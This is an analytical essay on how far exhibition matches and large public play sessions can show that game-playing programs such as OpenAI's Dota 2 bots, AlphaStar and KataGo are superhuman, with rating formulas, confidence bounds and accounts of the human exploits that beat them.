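# Exhibition matches and sustained human play as tests of game-playing AI

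## The games, the programs and how their strength is rated

Game-playing programs have usually become known through matches against strong human players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. Between 2017 and 2019, programs from OpenAI and DeepMind beat leading professionals at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. None of these matches lasted more than six games.

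Some programs with records of this kind later lost to players far below the champions. OpenAI Five, a program for Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions by two games to none on 13 April 2019, and OpenAI opened it to the public five days later. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 29 teams beat it a total of 42 times within four days, though it won 99.4% of its 7,257 games. In Go, the losses came years later. ELF OpenGo, a program from Facebook's researchers, won all twenty of its games against four professionals from the world's top thirty, and KataGo, which appeared in 2019, is stronger still. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that an amateur on the research team won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an ordinary Go server, without computer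 help. Other people have since used the same method against ELF OpenGo.

An exhibition match is a short, arranged contest between a program and chosen opponents who have played it little or not at all before. Sustained exposure is repeated play against the same program, long enough for people to study it and change how they play. The two can lead to very different conclusions about the same program. How much can a short match establish? What changes when people are allowed to play a program repeatedly, by any means they like? How much sustained play is needed to support a claim that a program is superhuman?

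### Three games

Go has the fewest rules. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and the stones never move. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the group and removes all its stones from the board. Because a group can be large, one capture late in the game can reverse the result.

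The game ends when both players pass in succession, and the player who holds more of the board wins. People usually agree which stones are dead (sure to be captured if play went on) and remove them before counting. Computer rules replace this agreement with automatic scoring. Wang and colleagues used computer rules in their experiments, and KataGo had trained under them. A stronger player can give a weaker one a handicap of several free stones at the start.

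Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each team defends a base in one corner of a square map and wins by destroying a structure called the ancient in the other team's base. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases and are lined with defensive towers. Each player controls one character, a hero. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps continually march down the lanes and attack any enemies they meet. Killing enemy creeps earns gold, which players use to make their heroes stronger. Players see only the parts of the map near their own team's units and buildings. Berner and colleagues' program played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items that let one player control several units.

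The game also has a one-against-one form, in which two heroes fight over the middle lane. Under the usual tournament rules, a player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying the first enemy tower. Creeps are important in this form because a tower shoots at heroes who come near it without creeps to draw its fire.

In StarCraft II, two players each build an economy and an army and try to destroy the other's. Each chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and call for different play. Most professionals specialise in one. Much of the map is hidden, so players must send units to see what the opponent is building, which is called scouting. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of its StarCraft II program, compares the game to rock-paper-scissors because no single strategy is best against all others. Blizzard Entertainment, the game's publisher,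 runs a public ranking ladder on Battle.net, its online service. The ladder pairs people of similar strength and sorts them into leagues, with Grandmaster at the top.

### Self-play, search and frozen programs

All of these programs learned mainly by self-play, in which a program plays against current or earlier copies of itself and a training algorithm adjusts its neural network to make choices that led to wins more likely. OpenAI Five started from random play and used no human games. It played its newest version in 80% of its training games and older versions in the other 20%. OpenAI (2018) chose this mixture to avoid "strategy collapse", in which a program's play narrows to whatever works against itself. At that stage it played 180 years' worth of games a day.

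Quantity does not guarantee variety, though. An early version of OpenAI's one-against-one bot defeated other bots but failed against humans. It began to beat people only after OpenAI randomised the health, speed and starting level of units during training, which put it in situations that its usual play would not have produced. DeepMind went further with AlphaStar, which first learned to imitate human games. Many versions of it then trained against one another in a league, some of them solely to beat one particular rival.

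Go programs add search to what the network has learned. For any position KataGo's network produces two things, a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses both to build a tree of future positions, one position at a time. Each step starts from the present position and walks down the tree, at every point taking the move *c* with the highest value of

average value of *c* + α · *p*(*c*) · √(*S* − 1) / (1 + *S*(*c*))

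Here *p*(*c*) is the network's probability for the move, *S* is the number of positions the search has examined from this point, *S*(*c*) is the number it has examined after that move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as *S*(*c*) grows. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. At the end the program chooses a move, favouring those the search examined most.

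Each such step is called a visit, and more visits make the program stronger. With one visit, KataGo plays directly from its network's initial output, while ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The search uses the same network to choose the opponent's replies, so the program prepares for an opponent that selects moves as it does. OpenAI's Dota 2 programs do not use search.

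A program is frozen if it does not learn or change between test games. In discussing the ranks of Go bots on public servers, Wang and colleagues point out that people can play a bot many times and adjust, while the bot stays the same. A mistake that someone finds in one game will still be there in later games. When AlphaStar joined the StarCraft II ladder in July 2019, it did not learn from its games there, but Upcomer's *DeepMind AI is joining Starcraft II players on ladder* noted that DeepMind might make changes to it during the test. A person may also face different opponents even when the programs are frozen. For AlphaStar's exhibition matches, DeepMind drew from a pool of trained networks without replacement, so the human faced a different network each game.

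### What a rating measures

The best-known rating system is Elo, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers gives the expected result. If A has rating *R*ᴀ and B has rating *R*ʙ, A's expected score per game (a win counts 1, a draw ½) is

*E*ᴀ = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ʙ − *R*ᴀ)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a 200-point lead gives 0.76, and a 400-point lead gives 0.91. After a game, A's rating changes by *K* × (actual score − *E*ᴀ), where *K* sets how fast ratings move. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) notes that the expected-score formula is both a model of game outcomes and the basis of a method for estimating ratings from results.

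In Go, for example, the top human had a rating of 3845 when Wang and colleagues wrote, and they estimated KataGo's at about 4500 with 512 visits per move. The 655-point difference gives the program an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−655/400)), or about 0.977, so the top human should win roughly one game in 44. With *K* = 10, the program would gain 0.2 points for a win and lose 9.8 for a defeat. An ordinary amateur, rated hundreds of points below the top human, should essentially never win.

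Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's 4500 rating through a chain of comparisons, not from games against leading professionals. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) notes that adding a constant to every rating changes no prediction, so someone has to tie a program's rating to the human scale. Wang and colleagues assumed that ELF OpenGo, at 80,000 visits, would beat the top human at least 90% of the time, and so placed it 400 points higher, at 4245. A later version of ELF was about 150 points better. An early KataGo network was slightly stronger than that version when both used 1,600 visits, and they applied that comparison at 80,000 visits too. The newest KataGo network, playing without search, won 27 of 3,200 games against the early network at 1,600 visits. From these differences, they rated the program without search at about 2738, the level of a weak professional, and adding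 search raised it to 4500.

Only twenty games in this chain were played against humans; the rest were between programs. According to a footnote in the same paper, a 20–0 record establishes only that the win rate is above 83%, at the usual 95% confidence. The estimated margin is so wide that the general conclusion, that KataGo with plenty of search outplays professionals in normal games, is probably safe, but the exact figure is less reliable.

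OpenAI measured its Dota 2 programs with TrueSkill, a later system that stores an estimate of each player's skill and the uncertainty in that estimate. Berner and colleagues set random play at 0 and found that a gap of about 8.3 points meant an 80% win rate. A hand-written program that could beat beginners but not amateurs scored near 105, and the version that beat the world champions scored 254. They rated the programs against a pool of 83 reference programs, most of them earlier versions of OpenAI Five. The score of 254 is therefore a good measure of OpenAI Five's progress over its earlier versions, but only an indirect measure of its strength against people.

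MMR, or matchmaking rating, is the number an online game keeps for each player to find suitable opponents. According to OpenAI's 2018 figures, a Dota 2 MMR of 2,500 was at the 46th percentile of players and 5,500 was at the 99th. StarCraft II uses a different MMR scale, on which DeepMind estimated its strongest early AlphaStar versions at around 7,000 from games inside its league. Blizzard Entertainment's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* explained that AlphaStar would play people on the public ladder under the normal matchmaking rules. A ladder rating comes from games against humans, so it is a different sort of evidence from a league estimate even when the two numbers are similar.

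All three systems rest on the assumption that one number per player can predict results against every opponent. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) explain in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that under Elo, if A is a 3-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 9-to-1 favourite over C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule because each choice beats one of the others and loses to the other (non-transitivity). All three choices get the same rating, so the ratings can't predict which one will win.

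Elo can rank players wrongly even where no such circle exists. Suppose three players meet equally often, and A beats both B and C 55% of the time while B beats C 95% of the time. A is the favourite against both, but Elo ranks B first because B wins more games overall. If each player plays one game against each rival, B wins an average of 1.40 games and A wins 1.10. Bertrand and colleagues prove that this happens for a range of such percentages.

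Their paper also grants that the ordering holds among many players, which is why Elo is useful in sports from chess to football. The assumption is least secure for an opponent unlike anyone in the pool that produced the ratings. No recorded game then bears directly on the result, so the accuracy of the prediction depends on the formula.

### The programs and the claims

The developers made different kinds of claims, given here in order of date. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) made a claim about a class of opponents, the world's top professionals. DeepMind's first AlphaStar announcement claimed that the program had achieved a first. In announcing KataGo's result, Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) compared it with another program, not with people; others described it as "superhuman". The later AlphaStar claim was about its position on the ladder, relative to "active players" on Battle.net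 in DeepMind (2019) and to "officially ranked human players" in the research paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Berner and colleagues made the strongest claim, presenting the victory over the world champions, OG, as a demonstration of superhuman performance.

| Date of claim | Program and game | Result behind it | What the makers claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
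| August 2017 | OpenAI's one-against-one bot, Dota 2 | Won a best-of-three on stage against the professional Dendi; unbeaten against many top professionals that week | OpenAI: beats the world's top professionals one against one under standard tournament rules |
| June 2018 | OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | Won games against amateur and semi-professional teams, under restrictions | OpenAI: has started to defeat amateur human teams |
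| January 2019 | AlphaStar, StarCraft II | Beat the professionals TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each, playing Protoss against Protoss | DeepMind: first AI to defeat a top professional player |
| February 2019 | KataGo, Go | Overtook ELF OpenGo's final version after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors | Wu: surpasses ELF with about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable methods |
| October 2019 | AlphaStar, StarCraft II | Online games against human players, with all three races | DeepMind: Grandmaster level with every race, above 99.8% of active players |
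| December 2019 | OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | Beat OG 2–0 in April 2019 | Berner and colleagues: first AI to defeat the world champions at an esport; superhuman performance on a difficult task |

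## What a short exhibition match shows: the 2017 Dota 2 bot

On 11 August 2017, OpenAI's one-against-one bot played the former world champion Danil Ishutin, known as Dendi, before thousands of people in Seattle at The International, the yearly Dota 2 world championship. Dendi lost the first game in about ten minutes, resigned the second and declined to play a third, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk's $1 billion AI startup made a surprise appearance*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, announced on Twitter that it was the first to defeat the world's best players in competitive esports.

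There are good reasons to take a match like this seriously. In the days before the Dendi match, the bot also played Arteezy, whom OpenAI considered the best player overall, and Sumail, whom it considered the best at one-against-one. Players of that standard punish ordinary mistakes quickly, and they don't want to lose to a machine in public. People already used the same rules among themselves, and OpenAI added no simplifications to help the bot. According to Guinness World Records' *First computer to beat a Dota 2 world champion*, the rules ban several items and sources of gold, and if neither side has won after ten minutes, the player with more kills wins. The last match took place on stage, so a defeat for the bot would also have been public.

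OpenAI also learned in Seattle how its bot compared with top professionals, which it had no other way of finding out. Its engineers had tracked the bot's TrueSkill rating for months, but that rating came from games between bots. In Y Combinator's podcast interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman recalled that the team put its chances at about even before the event. Their best human tester, a semi-professional, first lost to the bot on 8 July and later began losing regularly, but by then he was on holiday and playing on a poor laptop. The bot's ten straight wins over Arteezy were better evidence of its strength, because a player exactly equal to the bot would lose ten games in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

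Some people objected that the conditions were unequal even though the rules were the same, because the bot received exact positions and distances through a programming interface, while Dendi had to judge them by eye and then move a mouse. Fuzyll (2017) argued in *Fairness in Man vs. Machine Competitions* that nobody could tell whether the bot was better than Dendi until the two played under the same conditions. Brockman answered in *Did Elon Musk’s AI champ destroy humans at video games?* that researchers already knew how to make a program read a screen, so doing it here would have taught them little. OpenAI later gave the bot's reaction time as 67 milliseconds and accepted that such differences matter most in one-against-one play.

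The contest was also narrow, since both sides had to use the same hero, Shadow Fiend. Irpan's *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* suggests assuming, as a rule of thumb, that anything the developers haven't demonstrated doesn't work yet.

### What a record without losses can establish

Even a perfectly fair match has a statistical limit, because it contains so few games. Let *p* be the chance that the bot loses a game to a particular opponent. If *p* is the same in every game, and no game affects another, the chance of *n* wins in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

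(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For a 10–0 record this gives about 26%, for 6–0 about 39%, and for 2–0 about 78%. So ten straight wins are compatible with an opponent who would win one game in four over a longer series. Two straight wins rule out very little, since someone who beats the bot in two games out of three will still lose the first two games one time in nine. The 78% bound also applies to OpenAI Five's 2–0 win over OG in 2019.

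Doctors have the same problem when an operation has not yet gone wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons approximate the bound as 3/*n* when the number of patients, *n*, is more than 30. The approximation doesn't work for a match of two games, where it gives 150%, but it shows how slowly the bound falls. A bot would need about 60 wins without a loss to bring the bound down to 5%, and about 300 to bring it down to 1%.

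Published intervals are often a little wider than this formula suggests. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a paper on a program for the Chinese game *Honor of Kings*, gives the win rate behind an 8–0 record as between 63.1% and 100%. The loss rate could therefore be as high as 37%, compared with 31% from the formula above, because the paper uses a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one. The figure of 83% for ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record also comes from a two-sided interval.

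The more serious problem is that the formula assumes *p* stays the same, although a person can learn from each game against the bot. Suppose that someone needs twelve games to find a method that works. After those twelve losses, the formula will give an upper bound of 22% for *p*, but the player may then win most of the games that follow. No one could predict those wins from the 12–0 record alone.

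Something close to this happened that week in Seattle. On the Wednesday, OpenAI's semi-professional tester noticed that a new version of the bot took needless damage at the start of the game. He declared it broken and went in to kill it, but lost five times in a row before he worked out how to exploit the fault. A 5–0 record gives a bound of 45%, but that bound does not apply to games he played after he understood the bot.

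A very large number of games does not remove the difficulty either. In the *Honor of Kings* paper, top-ranked players could play the program as often as they liked, and it won 97.7% of 642,047 games, with a confidence interval less than a tenth of a percentage point wide. But the win rate is an average over all players, practised or not, and a few people with a reliable winning method would barely change it. Finding them would require looking at how each player's results changed from game to game.

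### Five days in Seattle

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), published five days after the Dendi match, lists the week's results. The MMR figures in the table are OpenAI's own. For comparison, OpenAI said that 99.99% of players were below 7,500.

| Day in August 2017 | Opponent and MMR | Version of the bot | Games won by bot – human | 95% upper bound on the bot's chance of losing a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
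| Monday 7 | Blitz, 6,200 | Monday's | 3–0 | 63% |
| Monday 7 | Pajkatt, 8,500 | Monday's | 2–1 | not a clean record |
| Monday 7 | CC&C, 8,900 | Monday's | 3–0 | 63% |
| Wednesday 9 | Arteezy, 10,000 | Two versions | 10–0 | 26%, if they are treated as one |
| Thursday 10 | Sumail, 8,300 | Thursday's | 6–0 | 39% |
| Thursday 10 | Sumail, 8,300 | Wednesday's | 1–2 | not a clean record |
| Friday 11 | Dendi, 7,300 | Friday's | 2–0 | 78% |

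After losing twice on Monday, Pajkatt tried buying a magic wand early in the game. The wand gains a charge when a visible enemy uses an ability nearby, and its owner can spend the charges to regain health. Pajkatt drew the bot into a fight it seemed certain to win, healed himself partway through and won. The bot was usually very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand.

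The gap arose because the bot did not choose its own purchases. Its training games used item builds, or sets of purchases, from a list of a few dozen that OpenAI had written, and none included an early wand. That night the engineers added one. They had no time to restart training, so they altered the run already in progress, and two people checked each change because everyone was tired. Training resumed at eleven on Tuesday morning, and from then on some of the bot's practice games included early wands.

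On Tuesday the bot faced commentators and lower-ranked players, who did not challenge it much. Wednesday's version took seemingly needless damage at the start. The engineers worked out that the bot had learned to look weak so that an opponent would attack, then turn and win the fight. This had worked against other copies of the bot, though a very good player could punish it. Arteezy was due at four o'clock, so the engineers combined two bots, using Monday's for the opening and the new one for the rest. They finished twenty minutes before he arrived.

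Arteezy lost three games to this combination. Meanwhile, the new bot trained for another three hours, and its copies learned not to take the bait, so the habit disappeared. Arteezy lost the rest of his games to that version. His 0–10 record therefore combines two shorter ones, and if the split was three and seven, the bounds are 63% and 35% instead of 26%.

All three of Monday's opponents and Arteezy thought that Sumail would figure the bot out. But Sumail lost six games on Thursday and called the bot unbeatable. He then played Wednesday's version, and OpenAI reports that "he goes 2–1", which most naturally means that he won two games and lost one.

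Arteezy's and Sumail's results may have differed because Sumail was better at this form of the game, or because he had learned enough from six losses to the newer bot to beat an older, slightly weaker one. The difference could also be luck, since a player with a 26% chance of winning each game wins at least two out of three about one time in six. Three games are too few to tell which explanation is right, but they do show that OpenAI could safely infer little about one leading professional from ten games against another.

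By Friday the bot had changed again. The version that beat Dendi won about 60% of its games against the one that Sumail had played. Guinness World Records credits the wins over Sumail and Dendi to a single version, but OpenAI's account contradicts this. The week's three most famous opponents each played a different version. The only public match was also the shortest, and its human player was the lowest-rated of the three.

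OpenAI described the week differently in its announcement that Friday. It said the bot had been "undefeated against many top professionals", and named Sumail and Arteezy. But Sumail had won two games against the bot the day before, and Pajkatt, who had a higher MMR than Sumail, had won one on Monday. Across all the listed games, the bot won 27 and lost 3.

The word can be defended, since the bot did win its short series against Pajkatt, Sumail's two wins came against a version that OpenAI had already replaced, and "many" top professionals need not mean all of them. Still, a reader who saw only the announcement would have concluded that no professional had won a game all week. To its credit, OpenAI published the losses itself a few days later.

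### More than a thousand games by any means

After the stage match, OpenAI ran the bot on about 50 computers at the venue and let visitors try to beat it by any means they liked. Visitors played over 1,000 games. Valve, which makes Dota 2, offered 50 prizes for beating the bot, each a decorative costume for Shadow Fiend. Visitors had won all 50 by the end of the night, htxt.co.za (2017) reported, and Dot Esports noted that the winners were not professionals.

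Szymon Sidor, a researcher on the project, said in the Y Combinator interview that professionals wanted to use the bot to improve their own play and were not much interested in finding odd ways to beat it. Visitors who wanted a costume did not share that aim, and they had no reputation to protect by playing properly. The professionals made a real effort to win their exhibition matches, but mostly by playing Dota well, which is what the bot had trained against.

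OpenAI sorted the successful methods into three kinds.

**Creep pulling.** The bot's creeps appear on the lane between its second and third towers. The player runs there just as they appear, gets them to chase him, and leads them away from the lane. He repeats this with each new group until dozens of creeps are following him around the map. The bot then lacks the creeps it needs in the lane to hold back the player's own, which gradually wear down its first tower. The game ends when that tower falls, so the player never has to win a fight. One of the prize winners described the general strategy as taking the first tower, which fits this method, but he did not say how he had done it.

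**The movement-speed purchase.** The player spends his starting gold on two cheap items: an orb of venom, which slows an enemy he hits, and a wind lace, which makes him faster. At level one he is then much quicker than the bot, so he can catch it and score an early kill. He then has to use his lead in gold and experience to get the second kill he needs.

Shadow Fiend has an attack called a raze, which deals damage at a set distance in front of him. A player who hits the bot with three to five razes in quick succession can kill it before it has gained a level. According to OpenAI, this takes a great deal of skill, and the players who managed it included several with a matchmaking rating (MMR) between 6,000 and 7,000.

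Only creep pulling is plainly an exploit, a repeatable way of winning that depends on a particular weakness in one opponent. Any human player would notice a crowd of creeps trailing round the map and go back to defend the tower. The speed purchase is closer to a legitimate opening that the bot had not learned. The level-one kill hardly counts as an exploit, because landing five razes on a moving target is good Dota.

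Sidor said that OpenAI had expected to see exploits, because a bot can learn only from what its training games contain. In self-play both sides come from the same program, so they share its blind spots. The bot probably lacked experience against the movement-speed purchase for the same reason as with Pajkatt's wand. If the combination was not on the list of builds, no copy of the bot ever bought it. The early razes probably worked because the bot's copies seldom attacked so hard so early, which gave it little practice in keeping its distance.

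Creep pulling is harder to reach by self-play, possibly because of the bot's rewards. OpenAI rewarded it for winning and for simpler things such as staying healthy and making last hits (landing the blow that kills a creep). A copy that ran off with one group of creeps would have missed last hits and got little in return. The benefit comes only after the player has done it many times, so trial and error would have tended to eliminate the behaviour before then. OpenAI did not give this explanation, but it fits what happened with the bait. The copies played that trick on each other, and three more hours of self-play removed it, whereas more self-play could not teach a defence against a tactic that no copy ever used.

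The event is also relevant to the complaints about fairness. The bot presumably had the same exact data and fast reactions in these games as it had on stage, but people still beat it by avoiding a contest of timing and precision.

We can't compute how often people beat the bot, because OpenAI published the rough number of games but not the number of wins, the number of players, or how many attempts each player made. The 50 prizes give a rough minimum for the number of wins. Dividing 50 by 1,000 doesn't give a reliable success rate of 5%, since people could have kept winning after the prizes ran out, and the prize games and the thousand games may not be exactly the same set. The event does show that dozens of players below professional level could beat a bot that had just beaten some of the best in the world, and that they learned how in less than a day.

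### Could OpenAI have fixed it?

OpenAI replied that for one-against-one play, dealing with these methods "would be similar to fixing the Pajkatt bug". Brockman similarly told The Verge that such a strategy would stop working once the bot had learned it.

The week in Seattle partly supports this reply. OpenAI reported no further losses to an early wand after Monday. On Thursday, Sumail noticed that the bot had begun to cast its razes from where he could not see it. Abilities cast out of an enemy's sight do not charge his wand, a rule that OpenAI's engineers had not known. So once wands were part of its training, the bot had worked out a counter that nobody had taught it. Less specific changes had also helped. Earlier, when a tester was consistently beating the bot, OpenAI increased the random variation in its training games and the tester began to lose.

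But the wand was easy to fix, because the engineers only had to add it to a list. The same step would probably deal with the speed purchase. Creep pulling is a behavior rather than an item, so OpenAI would have had to make some of the bot's training opponents do it, perhaps by rewarding them for it. That seems feasible, since the team had already used a separate reward to teach the bot to block its own creeps at the start of a game, but it is more work than adding to a list. In each case, a human also had to find the weakness first. Sumail won twice against a version that already had the wand fix, so that fix had not made the bot safe from strong players.

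OpenAI could have tested its claim about the one-against-one bot directly by retraining the bot on all three methods and inviting the public back, with prizes. It published no such test and moved on to the five-a-side game, so the claim remained a reasonable but untested prediction.

Dozens of professionals practised against the bot in the months after the tournament. Brockman and Sidor recalled that by November one of them had played it hundreds of games and was winning 20 or 30% of them. When asked whether this player had found strategies to exploit, Sidor said no, and that the player had become about as good as the bot at what the bot did. This suggests that a determined professional could learn to compete with the bot at its own style of play. It is weaker evidence that the exploits were gone, since Sidor also said that professionals were not looking for them.

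A program for another game did much better in front of the public. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a one-against-one bot for *Honor of Kings*, which plays much like Dota. Five professionals each played it in a best-of-five series, and together they won one game out of sixteen. At a Chinese games fair in August 2019, the developers offered a smartphone worth 600 dollars to any ranked player who could beat it. The bot lost 4 of 2,100 games. A strong one-against-one bot evidently need not have weaknesses that a crowd can find in a day, and in that respect OpenAI's optimism was reasonable. But *Honor of Kings* is a different game, and because the 2,100 games were spread over many visitors, each may have had little chance to learn.

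OpenAI did not expect the same patching to work for five-a-side Dota, where, it wrote, "such issues aren't exploits at all". Surprising the other team is a normal part of the full game, which Sidor called "one giant exploit". A program playing it would have to cope with situations that had never come up in its training.

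## Opening a program to thousands of teams: OpenAI Five Arena

OpenAI Five, the five-a-side program, lost to people several times before it beat the world champions. On 5 August 2018 it played a best-of-three before a live audience against five strong players, four of whom had played professionally. A Dota 2 game begins with a draft, in which the two sides take turns choosing heroes, and a good draft can largely decide the game. The program drafted for itself in the first two games and won them in about 22 and 25 minutes, roughly half the length of an even game. For the third, the audience deliberately chose a bad set of heroes for it, and the humans won in just under 36 minutes.

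OpenAI Five continually estimates its chance of winning, and OpenAI (2018) published the estimates from the end of each draft. They were 95% and 76.2% before the two wins and 2.9% before the loss. The estimates come from self-play, so they measure the program's chances with those heroes against a copy of itself. But human observers had thought the first draft about even, so the program may well have gained a large lead before the game began. The two wins are therefore partly evidence of good drafting, and the loss is weak evidence of bad play.

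The program's next two losses, at The International in Vancouver later that month, are harder to excuse. An outside party supplied the line-ups. paiN Gaming, one of the world's top 18 teams, won in 51 minutes, and a team of Chinese star players won in 45. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the program kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. OpenAI had also just dropped a rule that had helped the program by giving each hero its own indestructible courier, a unit that brings items from the shop. With these couriers, wounded heroes could heal without leaving an attack. The program had trained for only six days with the usual single courier, though OpenAI did not think the change had caused the defeats.

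By April 2019 the program had received eight times as much training. On 13 April, in San Francisco, it beat OG 2–0, and The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019) called the win comfortable. OpenAI also announced that the program had beaten three other professional teams 2–0 in private series. Even if all four teams counted as one opponent, these eight straight wins would still be consistent with a 31% chance of losing each game.

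OG's lack of practice is a better reason to discount the victory than its ranking. Professional teams prepare for tournaments with more than a hundred heroes, and they had little reason to study a game with 17. Berner and colleagues analysed the draft of the first game, and by the program's estimate OG's first choice raised OpenAI Five's chance of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%. OG's next two choices raised it further. Some people discounted the victory because OG was no longer the best team in the world. Irpan (2019), in *OpenAI Finals*, noted that one ranking placed it 11th at the time, but thought this unimportant because the program had beaten other professionals too.

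The pseudonymous writer gwern was disappointed by how little the match had tested. Both of the program's losses in Vancouver had come in long games, but OG never got far enough ahead to show whether it still had trouble in that situation. OG's N0tail thought his team mainly needed more games. In an interview after the match, which Irpan transcribed, he said OG would certainly win at least one game out of five and more often over ten. He believed they would be winning "very very reliably" after 50.

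### What OpenAI wanted to find out

OpenAI shared some of these doubts. Berner and colleagues write that beating the champions once shows a very high level of skill, but does not prove that a program can handle the variety of things people might try. When it announced the victory, OpenAI (2019) said it would open OpenAI Five to the public to learn how far the program "is exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten". Its 2017 bot had exploits, and OpenAI did not know whether OpenAI Five did too.

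OpenAI Five Arena was open for 78 hours, from Thursday evening, 18 April, until midnight on Sunday, 21 April. Anyone with an account on Steam, the service that distributes Dota 2, could register and play, and a public leaderboard recorded the results. People could also play alongside the program, with bots filling the empty places on their team. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports about 34,500 of these cooperative games, but only the 7,257 competitive games test how hard the program was to beat.

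While the OpenAI team was answering questions on Reddit during the event, a member posting as nadipity relayed a colleague's explanation that the team had exported a fixed version of the program from training a few days earlier, and that the public's games would not change it. Everyone therefore faced the same opponent all weekend, whereas the bot in Seattle in 2017 had changed almost daily. nadipity also said that people had an advantage over the program because they could learn from one game to the next and knew they were playing an AI.

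### Recounting the 99.4%

OpenAI Five won 7,215 of the 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. Berner and colleagues say in a footnote that the human team abandoned the game in 3,140 of those wins. They count these as wins because people mostly left when they were losing and the program never leaves. They add that a small number of teams probably left for technical or personal reasons.

Without the abandoned games, the program won 4,075 and lost 42, so its loss rate was about 1.0% instead of 0.6%. Neither rate is clearly the right one. Teams would probably have lost most of the games they abandoned, so leaving them all out makes the program look slightly too weak. But some teams quit before play started because they disliked the draft. A team that did this three times and then played a full game made only one real attempt to win, but the official count includes all four games.

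Berner and colleagues write in one place that the program won 99.4% of games, and in another that it defeated 99.4% of human players. Only the first is correct. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* has the same error in its headline, and its article pairs 4,075 wins with the 99.4% rate, which belongs to the larger total. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* puts the number of people who played competitively at 15,019, and GamesBeat reports that 115 players won at least once. These two figures are enough to calculate the share of players who never won.

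| What is counted | Total | Human successes | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| All competitive games | 7,257 | 42 wins | Won 99.4% |
| Games that nobody abandoned | 4,117 | 42 wins | Won 99.0% |
| Teams | 3,193 | 29 won at least once | 99.1% never beat it |
| Players | 15,019 | 115 won at least once | 99.2% never beat it |

The four percentages are close here, so the mistake barely affects the headline. They would differ more if the same people kept winning. A single team that won 500 games in a row would sharply lower the share of games but barely change the share of teams. None of these averages helps much to answer OpenAI's question of whether anyone could beat the program reliably.

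### Many teams, few games each

The Arena drew 3,193 teams, but most of them had little experience of the program. They played 7,257 games in all, an average of about 2.3 per team, or 1.3 if abandoned games are excluded. The typical team therefore had about as much experience of the program as OG did after its exhibition match, and most teams were much less skilled than OG.

Testing a program against many teams is a good way to find weaknesses that someone may stumble on at the first attempt. If one team in a thousand would arrive with a strange plan that happens to work, 3,193 teams will probably include a few such teams. This approach is much less useful for finding weaknesses that take 20 games to understand, since hardly anyone will play that many. Irpan had predicted before the event that scale would matter more than skill and that somebody would find a trick the program handled badly.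 N0tail's prediction was about repeated play against the program, which the Arena hardly tested. Fifty games of 45 minutes take 37.5 hours, and the most persistent person in the Arena played for nearly 30, according to GamesBeat. Quick defeats would leave time for more games, but few teams can have come near 50.

Players shared what they found, which partly made up for the lack of depth. ONE Esports describes Reddit threads and groups on Discord, a chat service, where players discussed the program's weaknesses. A team that read these discussions could start with knowledge from dozens of other teams' games, but its five players still needed practice together to use that knowledge well.

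Some evidence suggests that playing longer helped. GamesBeat reported a 24% win rate for teams that won at least once. If this figure pools all their games, those teams played about 175 games to get their 42 wins, or about six games each, compared with 2.3 for teams in general. The difference could reflect learning, but stronger teams may also have been more willing to continue, and a team that has just won has a good reason to play again.

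### How one team won ten games in a row

One team won ten games in a row, nearly a quarter of all human wins. The same formula as before, applied to this team, puts its chance of winning each game at 74% or more. That estimate is a little too generous because the team was chosen after the fact for having the best run among thousands of teams. Luck is still not a plausible explanation, since a team with a 24% chance of winning each game, the average among the winners, would win ten straight about once in 1.6 million attempts.

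Sources differ on how many other teams had winning streaks. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that three others won three in a row. GamesBeat listed four teams with two straight wins, three with three and one with ten. WIN.gg mentioned only two teams, with streaks of three to ten games.

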